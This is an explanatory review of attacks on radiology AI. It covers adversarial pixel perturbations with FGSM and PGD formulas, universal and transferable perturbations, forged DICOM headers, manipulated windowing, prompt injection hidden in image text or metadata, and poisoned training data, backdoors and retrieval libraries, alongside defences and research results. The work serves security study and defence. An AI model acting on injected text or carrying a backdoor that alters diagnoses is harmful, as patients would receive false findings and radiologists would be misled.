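# Attacks on radiology AI: altered images, altered DICOM metadata and manipulated reports

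## How radiology AI works and where it can be attacked

Radiology AI is software that analyses medical images such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) scans and mammograms. Some products mark or measure a suspicious area and leave the rest to the radiologist, the doctor who interprets the scan. Others draft the written report. Products of the first kind are already on sale in the United States. *FDA Clears Chest CT AI Software* (Hall, November 2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices, cleared software that measures lung nodules and coronary calcium on chest CT. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes another cleared tool, which locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays.

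An attack on such software deliberately changes something it reads or learns from to make its output wrong. The change may be to the pixels of the scan, the metadata stored with them, text that reaches the model, or the data the model learns from. Researchers have shown all of these in experiments, but Kelly, Quinn and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence*, knew of no real case in which someone had altered scans to add or remove disease. Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, still found that threat models for clinical AI rested mainly on laboratory demonstrations.

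### From the scanner to the model

Suppose a patient has a chest CT to follow up a lung nodule, a small growth that may be cancer. The scanner measures how strongly the tissues absorb X-rays and computes a stack of slices, each a grid of numbers. It saves the slices as DICOM files. DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) is the standard file format and network protocol for medical images. Each file contains the pixels and a DICOM header, which holds metadata about the patient, the examination and how to interpret the pixels.

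Software that opens a DICOM file generally assumes that a scanner produced the pixels and that nobody has changed them since. The DICOM standard offers digital signatures, but a signature helps only if the receiving software verifies it. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Mirsky and colleagues added signs of lung cancer to some scans and removed them from others; they concluded that encryption and signatures were the best protection. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Chung and colleagues observed that medical data exchange had no universally shared way to authenticate a sender or to verify that a message had arrived intact.

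The files then go to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores medical images and sends them to viewers and AI tools. The doctor's order and the patient's history usually travel separately, as messages in a text standard called HL7. According to Kelly and colleagues, HL7 has no encryption of its own and relies on a lower layer of the network to provide it. They also describe "flat" hospital networks, on which any device can reach any other with few controls in between. A PACS on such a network may accept files from any device that connects to it. If a DICOM server is open to the internet, the sender does not have to be in the building. The threat model in *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) includes inserting and replacing records as well as stealing them.

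Some program must now decide which AI model receives the scan. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs at six Canadian institutions. It queries the PACS about once a minute, uses DICOM metadata to pick out eligible studies, copies them to a local server and starts the models its rules select for that type of scan, site and care pathway. At the Montreal Heart Institute, where the models read angiograms (X-ray films of the heart's arteries), 92 of 607 jobs failed over about six weeks, all because the study contained no series of the type the model needed. The platform stopped these jobs before the model ran.

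Comparing a header with a list of requirements is a useful check against accidents, but an attacker can pass it with a false header that meets the requirements. Some pipelines analyze the image first. The echocardiography models on the same platform, for example, need a separate classifier to identify which view of the heart a video shows. The rules can also be wrong. An audit of the platform found one model whose own description file named the wrong type of scan.

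Before the model runs, preprocessing turns the stored numbers into the input it expects. On a CT scan each number stands for a density on the Hounsfield scale, where water is 0 and air is about −1,000. Software picks a window, with centre c and width w, and converts each density h to a grey level

(h − c) / w + ½,

cutting off anything below 0 or above 1. With a typical lung window (c = −600, w = 1,500) a hazy nodule at −600 comes out mid-grey, at 0.5. With a soft-tissue window (c = 40, w = 400) everything below −160 turns black, and the same nodule vanishes. The constants that turn stored values into Hounsfield units come from the header, and the window settings may as well. Preprocessing code uses them as it finds them.

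*CoDA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attacked models through these intermediate steps. It used only the kinds of changes that imaging workflows already make: smooth shading like that from a scanner, different window and contrast settings, and resizing and compression on export. For each image, it searched for the settings most likely to flip a model's answer while keeping a standard similarity score, which is 1 for identical images, at or above a fixed limit. On a yes-or-no task with chest X-rays, the accuracy of a model called Rad-CLIP fell from 85.5% to 33.5% with the limit at 0.9 and to 28.0% at 0.8. The search used the correct answer and the model's scores for every image, so these results apply to a determined attacker who can query the model repeatedly and are weak evidence of what careless export settings would do.

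### Kinds of model

A classifier sorts scans into categories, such as nodule or no nodule, usually by computing a score. A segmentation model outlines an organ or a tumour by labelling every pixel or voxel (a 3D pixel). *SoK*, a survey of healthcare AI security (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), lists detection as a separate task, in which the model locates a region of interest.

These models return an output for any grid of numbers of the right size. Unless the developers add a separate check, a nodule classifier will score a doctored file or a picture of a knee without flagging it. Changes too small for a radiologist to notice can also change the score substantially. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong output. The best-known kind uses tiny pixel changes calculated from the model's gradients.

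A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. The text it reads may include the user's question, the patient's history and any words visible in the image. The model cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in the input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists metadata and images among the places where such text can be hidden. An attacker may not need direct access to the conversation. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* warns that injections can arrive through plug-ins, middleware or retrieval systems without the user's knowledge.

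A report generation model, often a VLM, drafts the written radiology report from a scan. These products are newer, and regulators have been slower to allow them on the market. Imaging Technology News' *New AI Model for Chest CT Exams Now Available from HOPPR* (2026) describes a model that turns a whole chest CT into narrative text, which HOPPR offers to development teams. Aidoc, whose clinical AI platform serves nearly 2,000 hospitals, has an FDA "breakthrough" designation for a tool that drafts chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up review but does not permit sale.

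Harrison.ai also received FDA Breakthrough Device designation in November 2026, for a drafting tool that remains investigational. The tool reads the current image, relevant earlier images, the patient's clinical history and earlier reports, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). An attacker could target any of these inputs, and one who cannot alter the current CT might still be able to alter an earlier report.

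### Back to the radiologist

The model's output usually returns to the PACS. *MAIA* (2025) describes a research platform for medical AI in which a scan goes from the PACS to a segmentation model, and the result returns as a DICOM segmentation file that other clinical tools can use. An altered file could mislead those tools, just as an altered scan could mislead the model.

Finally, the radiologist reviews the images and the AI output and signs the report. This catches many errors, but it is not an independent check when an attacker has changed the scan itself, because the radiologist and the model are then looking at the same false image. Radiologists also have to trust drafts to some extent for the drafts to be useful. In Harrison.ai's pilot study, a draft cut reporting time by 49%. In its internal validation, the drafts contained, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist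 had missed. These are the company's own figures, but if they hold up, radiologists will have good reason to take drafts seriously, and they will place the same trust in a manipulated draft.

Kadoury and colleagues report that clinicians in Montreal formally rated only 14.9% of the reports that the models returned over 13 weeks. Of 140 negative ratings, 19 concerned the wrong series or the wrong side of the body. Nobody suggests that an attacker caused these errors, but a false DICOM header could produce the same ones, and they would look like ordinary mistakes.

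### Attacks that begin before the scan

Attackers can also compromise a model before a patient is scanned. Data poisoning means corrupting the data that a model learns from or retrieves. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a classifier might read every scan correctly except those with a particular small mark in one corner.

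Training fits a model to the images and labels it receives, whether or not they are correct. Kelly and colleagues point out that an intruder could corrupt the labels, and that the damage might go unnoticed until someone evaluates the finished model. A backdoor is harder to find because ordinary test scans do not contain the trigger that activates it. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* cites work in which a small number of samples was enough to poison medical imaging models. It also singles out federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their scans, because one malicious participant can corrupt the model for all of them.

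Hospitals that download a finished model rely on its supplier for all of this. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) lists threats that include hidden malicious logic in model weights or the code that loads them, and software packages that someone has tampered with upstream.

Some systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a library for similar cases or documents and adds them to the model's input as reference material before it answers. An attacker who can add entries to that library can influence the answer without retraining the model.

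### How to classify the attacks

Attacks differ in where they enter the system, what the attacker knows, when they happen, what they are for, and whom they deceive.

An attack can enter through the pixels, the header, the preprocessing, the text that reaches a VLM, or the training data and reference library. The point of entry largely determines who could carry out the attack. For example, a radiographer can type words onto an image, but altering a training set requires access to a developer or a data supplier.

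Attacks can be classified by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internal parameters, and in a black-box attack they do not. Chang and colleagues add a grey-box category for attackers who have similar data or a similar model of their own. These attackers rely on transfer, which means that an attack built on one model also works on another. Finlayson and colleagues thought medicine was especially vulnerable to transfer attacks because so many published imaging models started from the same few pretrained networks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it.

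Attacks can be grouped by whether they happen during training or use, but two kinds don't fit neatly into either group. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* separates poisoning during training from "evasion" of a working model, and *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* separates threats before deployment from threats after it. A backdoor needs access twice, once to plant it and once to present the trigger. Poisoning a reference library corrupts data, as training attacks do, but it can happen while the system is in daily use. Research has concentrated on evasion, which was the subject of 43.8% of the studies that Chang and colleagues surveyed.

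An attacker may want to hide a finding, invent one, or degrade the AI's performance generally. An attacker who hides or invents a finding usually targets a particular patient and may need to succeed only once. General degradation shows up in average performance, which a hospital may not track. These categories exclude theft of patient data, which is a serious problem for hospitals but does not change the diagnosis.

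Attacks also differ in whether they deceive the model, the radiologist or both. A faint perturbation deceives the model while the scan still looks normal to the radiologist, so the two may disagree and someone may look again. A realistic fake tumour can deceive both. A manipulated report deceives the radiologist through the model, even though the scan is genuine. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* notes that sticker-like patches on an image, another way to attack models, are often easy for people to spot.

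The review *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* (Dietrich, Gong and Patlas, 2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge, goals, timing and computational frequency. The first three match the scheme above. In the wider literature on adversarial examples, frequency separates attacks computed in a single step from those refined over many. This distinction is important for pixel perturbations but of little use for a changed header field or a sentence typed onto an X-ray, which need hardly any computation. Classifying those attacks by their point of entry is more informative.

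A special report by Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues in a journal of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) divides threats to large language models differently. According to RSNA's summary, *Special Report Highlights LLM Cybersecurity Threats in Radiology* (2025), AI-inherent threats act on the model itself, for instance through false training data or by getting round its built-in restrictions. Other threats act on the systems around it and lead to data breaches, manipulated results or loss of service. This split helps decide whether the model's developer or the hospital's IT department should deal with a problem. It is less useful for altered scans, where the attacker typically needs both a weakness in the model and a way to reach the file.

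Rahi and colleagues object to the separation more directly. They compiled 1,214 records of techniques used by 44 threat groups, malware families and campaigns that have targeted healthcare, and they argue that the same techniques would reach clinical AI without modification. Twelve of the 44 used valid accounts, meaning the intruder logged in like a member of staff. The researchers extended their findings from hospital networks to AI by mapping between two catalogues of techniques, partly using their own inference. The mapping shows that existing attackers could reach these systems, but not that any has tried.

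### Why anyone would do it

Researchers discuss money more than any other motive. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud cost the United States as much as $272 billion in 2011, and note that some providers already choose whichever billing codes pay best. They expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm a diagnosis before paying, which would let anyone able to manipulate the algorithm influence the payment. They made a similar argument about clinical trials. Regulators increasingly accept imaging measurements as evidence that a drug works, and one study put the median revenue of a cancer drug at $1.67 billion within four years of approval. A company could bias a trial's result by altering genuine scans from the right patients.

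Instead of altering an image, a fraudster could submit a scan from someone who has the disease. Finlayson and colleagues reply that medical images are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could catch the swap by comparing the new scan with the patient's earlier ones. A slightly altered scan of the right patient would pass that check. They add that an attacker could pick borderline cases, on which specialists already disagree. Their reply is reasonable, but the scenario depends on insurers using such algorithms to approve payment, which was a forecast in 2018.

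Patients and staff can also have reasons to attack radiology AI. Chang and colleagues suggest that a patient might want a false negative to avoid the stigma of a diagnosis, or a false positive to move up a surgical waiting list, and that a clinician might want false findings to justify unnecessary treatment. They cite a US prosecution of 193 people, 76 of them medical professionals, over healthcare fraud schemes that caused $1.6 billion in losses. The case was not an attack on AI, but it makes a dishonest insider plausible, and an insider already has access that an outsider would have to obtain.

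Extortion has the clearest precedent. In 2021 ransomware struck all 54 acute hospitals of the Irish health service. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* describes how junior radiologists went to electronics shops for external hard drives while colleagues wrote reports by hand in triplicate. The attackers did not need to mislead a model, which suggests that criminals who want a ransom may never bother to, because locking the files is simpler. A threat to corrupt scans silently would give attackers a different kind of leverage, since the hospital could restore its system and still not know which images to trust.

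Attackers could also target a particular person. Walter's *AI could alter images, trick radiologists into misdiagnosing cancer patients* quotes researchers who imagined a false diagnosis for a political candidate or a company executive, meant to swing an election or a takeover. They also imagined malicious software that lies dormant on many devices and causes occasional misdiagnoses until the public loses confidence in the health system. That would require wide access over a long time, rather than the one convincing scan needed for a false diagnosis of one person.

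### Attack types, entry points and weaknesses

| Attack | Point of entry | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Small pixel perturbation | Image, before the model reads it | The model's output can swing on changes that people do not notice |
| Finding added or removed by a generative model | Image, in storage or in transit | Viewers and models accept pixels without proof of origin |
| Manipulated shading, windowing or compression | Preprocessing and export | The model depends on image statistics that routine processing alters |
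| False metadata | DICOM header | Routing and preprocessing use header values without comparing them with the pixels |
| Prompt injection or a false written finding | Text in the image, header, history or retrieved documents | A VLM does not reliably separate instructions and claims from evidence |
| Manipulated report | Any input to a report generation model | A fluent draft can carry a false finding to a radiologist who relies on it |
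| Poisoned training data | Training images or labels | Training fits false examples as readily as true ones |
| Backdoor | Training data or model files, then a trigger in the scan | Ordinary tests do not contain the trigger |
| Poisoned reference library | Cases or documents that a RAG system retrieves | Retrieved material enters the model's input as if it were reliable |

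## Small pixel changes that mislead image classifiers

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. It classified 94.9% of its test images correctly. They then changed the pixels of those images by amounts too small to notice, and the model got every one wrong. Much of the later work on adversarial examples in radiology repeats this experiment with other scans, other models and attackers who know less about the model.

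The model was a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The researchers fine-tuned it using only chest X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" or "no finding" from the public ChestX-Ray14 dataset. For the white-box attack, they calculated the pixel changes from the model's own parameters. For the black-box attack, they trained a second ResNet-50, calculated the changes on that one, and gave the altered images to the original model, whose accuracy fell to 15.1%.

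They also tried adversarial patches, which visibly cover part of the image. They optimized a single patch over the whole training set, at varying positions, angles and sizes, so that it would work on any X-ray. As a control, they pasted on patches made from the ordinary X-rays that the model classified most confidently.

| Test images | Accuracy | AUROC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.9% | 0.937 | 96.1% |
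| White-box perturbation | 0% | 0.000 | 100% |
| Black-box perturbation | 15.1% | 0.014 | 92.6% |
| Control patch from an ordinary X-ray | 92.1% | 0.539 | 95.8% |
| White-box adversarial patch | 0% | 0.000 | 98.8% |
| Black-box adversarial patch | 9.7% | 0.004 | 83.3% |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model gives a random diseased image a higher disease score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means that the model scores every healthy image above every diseased one. With the control patch, accuracy barely moved but AUROC fell almost to 0.5, so the model could hardly tell diseased images from healthy ones. The researchers say that adversarial patches were far more powerful, but the control patch, an ordinary piece of X-ray in the wrong place, also did real damage.

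The model was also more confident about the white-box images than about genuine ones. A hospital that sent only low-confidence cases for human review would have caught very few of these errors.

### How a small change adds up

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss. The simplest way to do this is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

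x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x; θ), y))

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, x_adv is the altered image, f is the model, θ is its parameters and L is the loss. The label y is the answer the attacker wants to move the model away from, which is the correct diagnosis or, if the attacker does not know it, the model's own answer. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, how quickly the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. Each pixel therefore becomes brighter or darker by ε, the perturbation budget, whichever the gradient indicates will increase the loss.

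A linear model shows why this works. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results to get a score z, and converts the score to a disease probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 of them. Let the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, and let ε be 1/255, one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image. An attacker who wants to hide the disease darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. All the small effects then point the same way, and the score falls by

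50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 1.97.

A disease probability of 0.80 corresponds to a score of ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39. After the attack, the score falls to about −0.58 and the probability to about 0.36. The model classifies the patient as healthy, although no pixel has changed by more than one grey level.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and each pixel moves up or down by 1/255 at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical shift in the score is 0.01 × 1/255 × √50,176, or about 0.009. The attacker's shift is 224 times as large. This is why a model can classify noisy scans accurately and still fail on an adversarial example.

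Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same method to work. In one of their tests, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Because a deep network does curve, the best direction changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the method behind Finlayson and colleagues' perturbations, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

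x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ⁱ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x⁽ⁱ⁾; θ), y)) )

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the image after i steps, and α is the step size. After each step, the projection Π pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. Finlayson and colleagues took 20 steps with ε = 0.02, which is about five grey levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

### CT, mammography and MRI

Testing a single perturbation size doesn't show how small a perturbation can be and still succeed. In *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Umrao and colleagues at Yale (2021) tested a range of sizes on three types of cancer imaging. They fine-tuned a separate VGG16, another standard pretrained network, for each type, using 2,600 lung nodules from CT, 1,696 breast lesions from mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions from MRI. Each model had to decide whether a lesion was cancer,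 and a third of the images formed the test set.

| Accuracy of Joel and colleagues' models | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 41.8% | 45.4% | 61.4% |
| PGD, ε = 0.002 | 26.9% | 27.7% | 24.3% |
| PGD, ε = 0.004 | 25.6% | 23.9% | 6.4% |
| PGD, ε = 0.002, after adversarial training | 67.7% | 63.4% | 87.2% |

By ε = 0.004, about one grey level in an 8-bit image, the attack had done nearly all the damage it could. The MRI model's accuracy fell to 6.36%, exactly the share of unaltered images it had got wrong. The mammography model's accuracy fell to its original error rate, 23.57%, at ε = 0.006, and the CT model's came within about a point of its own error rate. The attack probably reversed nearly every answer, which turned the models' original mistakes into correct answers. The CT model's 25.6% accuracy at ε = 0.004 is therefore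 no sign of resistance. Taking several steps clearly helped, since one-step FGSM with the same budget of 0.004 left the MRI model at 43.0%.

Joel and colleagues ran the same attacks on two non-medical datasets and concluded that medical models are more fragile. At ε = 0.004, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, fell only from 86.1% to 71.9%, and accuracy on handwritten digits hardly changed. But those images measured 32 × 32 pixels, while the CT and MRI images measured 224 × 224 and so had 49 times as many pixels. In the linear example, the shift in the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels if the size of the weights stays the same. Some of the difference in fragility may therefore come from image size.

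Joel and colleagues also removed the fifth of test images whose classifications flipped most easily. Accuracy on the rest rose by 5.9 percentage points for CT, 3.7 for mammography and 5.2 for MRI. The researchers suggest passing such easily flipped cases to a radiologist, which could be worth doing even in a hospital that is never attacked.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its usual mathematical form in 2017:

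min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The perturbation is δ, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change it makes to any pixel. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. E is the average over the training images and their labels. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on these worst cases. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with an attack such as PGD and recalculate the perturbations as the model changes.

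Joel and colleagues made half of each training batch adversarial and left the other half unaltered. Against PGD at ε = 0.002, this recovered 40.8 percentage points of accuracy for CT, 35.7 for mammography and 62.9 for MRI. No model regained its accuracy on unaltered images, and the protection weakened as the perturbations grew. When the perturbations used in training were too large, the models stopped learning. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports more generally that adversarial training rarely restores baseline performance and often reduces overall accuracy somewhat.

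The Yale test was fairly easy for the defence because the models faced the same type of attack they had trained on, with pixel changes no larger than those used in training. An attacker could use another method or larger changes.

### One perturbation for every image

PGD needs a new calculation for each scan, whereas a universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, built such patterns by going through the training images one at a time, adding a small FGSM step for each and keeping the total perturbation within a limit. They tested the patterns on seven network architectures that classified chest X-rays as pneumonia or normal and averaged 98.4% accuracy on unaltered images.

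They measured success by the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes. One pattern fooled an Inception V3 network on about 80% of test images, while random patterns of the same size fooled it on about 3%. The pattern was larger than anything in the Yale study. One version limited the change to each pixel to about 10 grey levels out of 255, roughly ten times the Yale limit of 0.004 of the full range. The researchers still described the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals.

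Universal patterns can also push a classifier toward a chosen diagnosis. At half that size, they made the Inception V3 network label 93.3% of X-rays as pneumonia when that was the target, and 96.1% as normal when that was the target. Without an attack, the network assigned each label about half the time.

Adversarial training helped less here than at Yale, but the test was harder. After each of five rounds of retraining, Hirano and colleagues built a new universal perturbation against the retrained model. The fooling rate for untargeted patterns fell from 81.7% to 46.7%, but the model still missed most of the pneumonia cases because it labeled most of the altered X-rays normal. Half of the test images showed pneumonia, so labeling most images normal gives a fooling rate of about 50%. Retraining worked much better against patterns aimed at a pneumonia diagnosis, reducing their success rate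 from about 95% to the 50% expected without an attack.

Keeping scans private does not prevent these attacks, because an attacker who has the model can build the pattern from ordinary photographs instead of medical images. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, converted 100,000 photographs to grey and used them to build perturbations against the same chest X-ray models. The fooling rate reached about 50%, because the models classified most of the altered X-rays as normal, including those with pneumonia.

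Minagi and colleagues traced part of the weakness to pretraining. Fine-tuning changes a large pretrained network little, so it still responds to photographs in much the same way. When they trained an Inception V3 network on the X-rays from scratch, perturbations made from photographs were less effective but still worked. Accuracy on unaltered X-rays was 97.8%, against 97.6% with pretraining, so in this case the extra protection required longer training but did not reduce accuracy.

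### What makes an attack transfer

Most attackers will not have a hospital's model, so they will have to craft altered images on a substitute and rely on those images also fooling the target. Finlayson and colleagues' black-box attack used a substitute with the same architecture, pretraining and training data as the target, so their result may overstate how easy this is.

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, varied these conditions one by one. Their attacker could not inspect the target model or send it test queries. For radiology, they used two architectures, Inception-v3 and Densenet-121, and all 112,120 X-rays in ChestX-Ray14, which has labels for 14 types of abnormality and "no finding". The perturbation budget was 1% of the intensity range. Without an attack, the average AUROC was 0.78 for pretrained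 models and 0.75 for models trained from scratch. The table shows the AUROC remaining under attack, averaged over FGSM and PGD.

| Pretraining on photographs | Architecture | Training images | Target's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | Same | Same | 0.31 |
| Both models | Different | Same | 0.50 |
| Neither model | Same | Same | 0.48 |
| Neither model | Same | Different | 0.56 |
| Neither model | Different | Same | 0.64 |
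| Neither model | Different | Different | 0.65 |

Shared pretraining helped the attacker about as much as a shared architecture did. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretrained models keep some features learned from photographs, so their boundaries between "diseased" and "healthy" are similar, and a perturbation that moves an image across one model's boundary often moves it across the other's. Different training images also weakened the attack, even though both sets came from the same source. A model that a hospital trains on its own scans should be harder to attack than these figures indicate, if the attacker has no access to those scans.

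Bortsova and colleagues also checked that the perturbation's effect came from its pattern, not just from the noise it added. They shuffled the perturbation's pixels at random and added the result to the X-rays. The average AUROC stayed at 0.75, as expected from the linear example.

Pretraining is hardest to give up when data are scarce. With a tenth of the development data, a pretrained model scored 0.69 on unaltered X-rays and a model trained from scratch scored 0.64. When the X-rays were altered using a substitute model with the same architecture but different training images, the pretrained model fell to 0.58 and the model trained from scratch scored 0.63. Most small hospitals would reasonably choose the pretrained model because it performs better in everyday use, even though it does slightly worse under attack.

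On chest X-rays, universal perturbations that Hirano and colleagues built on Inception V3 transferred badly, fooling other architectures only about 10% of the time. An attacker can improve the odds by building one perturbation against several models at once. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) did this with large models for microscope images. As the pool of models grew, the perturbation worked more evenly on models outside the pool but had a less severe effect on those inside it. Radiology models may behave differently.

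The evidence on transfer is also narrow in other ways. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues noted that the few studies of chest X-ray robustness had mostly tested normal-versus-disease classifiers. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) observes that most transfer experiments test transfer between models from similar families, chiefly convolutional networks like the ones above, so they are a poor guide to whether attacks transfer to a vision-language model.

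Researchers disagree about whether developers should respond with secrecy. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of security-critical systems publish less about architecture, pretraining and data, and use fewer standard components, while staying open about how they tested the system. Hirano and colleagues consider secrecy unrealistic because hospitals need to pool scarce data and reuse existing networks, and because an attacker who can query a model can estimate a perturbation from its outputs alone. Bortsova and colleagues' results support some secrecy, since they show that an attacker with a poor substitute model does much worse. But their study excluded attackers who can query the target model, so it doesn't address Hirano and colleagues' objection about queries.

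### Detection errors and localization errors

Many radiology tools both classify an image and mark where the finding is, and an attack can damage one output without the other. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*.

The attacked model helps physicists choose CT settings that keep the radiation dose low and the images usable. It does not diagnose patients. Hospitals can scan a phantom, a plastic block with faint cylinders inside, and ask people how well they can see the cylinders at each dose. The model replaces those people. It is a U-Net, a network whose encoder condenses the image and whose decoder expands it again. The encoder's output becomes a score from 0 (no object) to 3 (object certainly present), and the decoder produces a map of where the object is.

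With full access to the model, Balli and colleagues used FGSM to attack the score and the position separately. Attacks on the score succeeded up to 75% of the time with changes that people could not see. Attacks on the position succeeded about 25% of the time with small changes and 42% with moderate ones. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, succeeded 52% of the time against the score and 55% against the position, so the position was not consistently harder to attack. A successful attack could make the model misjudge how visible a faint object is at a given dose, or judge its visibility correctly but give the wrong position.

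Adversarial training worked well here only when the researchers generated new examples throughout training. Retraining on a fixed set of older ones did not help. Training on new examples that targeted the score cut the Carlini-Wagner success rate to 7%. Small FGSM perturbations almost stopped working, but large ones still succeeded up to about 60% of the time. Training against attacks on the score also made the position harder to attack, presumably because both outputs depend on the same encoder. The model's agreement with human observers on unaltered images did not fall.

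These results are better than Yale's, but the Carlini-Wagner figure should be treated with some caution. Balli and colleagues note that attacks on undefended networks can approach 100% success, but theirs succeeded only about half the time with full access to the model. They had to adapt a method designed for classifiers to a model that outputs a single continuous score, and the method may have been a poor fit. A better-adapted attack might get past the trained model more than 7% of the time.

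### Would a perturbation survive in a hospital?

All of these researchers attacked research models, and none sent an altered image through a working PACS. Bortsova and colleagues assumed that the altered image went straight into the neural network. In a hospital, an attacker would usually have to change the file before other software resizes, windows and perhaps compresses it.

Rounding is the simplest obstacle to these attacks. The accuracy of Joel and colleagues' CT model fell to 41.8% at ε = 0.001, but in an 8-bit image that change is only a quarter of a grey level, so saving the file would round it away. DICOM files often store 12 bits per pixel, which gives 4,096 grey levels. The same change is then about four levels, large enough to survive rounding.

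Resizing an image can weaken an attack that doesn't account for it. For example, software might shrink an X-ray from 2,240 pixels across to 224 by averaging blocks of 10 × 10 pixels. Changes that vary at random within each block then become about ten times smaller. An attacker who knows about the resizing can change all 100 pixels in a block the same way, so that averaging leaves the change intact. Cropping can also disrupt a perturbation by shifting it relative to the network's input.

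Windowing can strengthen an attack or erase it. In a lung window 1,500 Hounsfield units wide, a perturbation of one grey level is about 6 units. If the hospital's software instead applies a soft-tissue window 400 units wide, the same perturbation becomes nearly four grey levels in soft tissue. Air-filled lung turns black in that window, so the perturbation disappears there, but it survives on a solid nodule, which is about as dense as soft tissue. The attacker therefore needs to know the preprocessing as well as the model. Chen and colleagues' *CoDA* showed that an attacker who knows the preprocessing can use the window settings themselves as the attack.

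Lossless compression, which many archives use, leaves the image unchanged. Lossy compression discards fine detail, and adversarial perturbations are largely fine detail. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compressing photographs often undid small FGSM perturbations but failed against larger ones. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) proposed compression, cropping and coarser pixel values as deliberate defences. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) describes similar defences for medical images, including a version of JPEG redesigned to protect segmentation models and a method that makes several noisy copies of a scan at the time of diagnosis. Other researchers look for traces of the attack, an approach that *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image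 Analysis Systems* (2019) examined early. Compression not intended as a defence is less dependable than any of these methods, because the attacker can make the perturbation larger.

Larger perturbations are easier to see, and they are harder to hide in radiology images than in those from other specialties. Bortsova and colleagues compared altered X-rays, retinal photographs and microscope images side by side with the originals. At 1% of the intensity range, changes to the X-rays were subtle but visible, while those to the other images were almost invisible. In their black-box tests, perturbations became visible before the attacks were highly effective. The researchers judged visibility by eye themselves and recommended a blinded study with medical experts. A radiologist without the original for comparison would presumably notice less.

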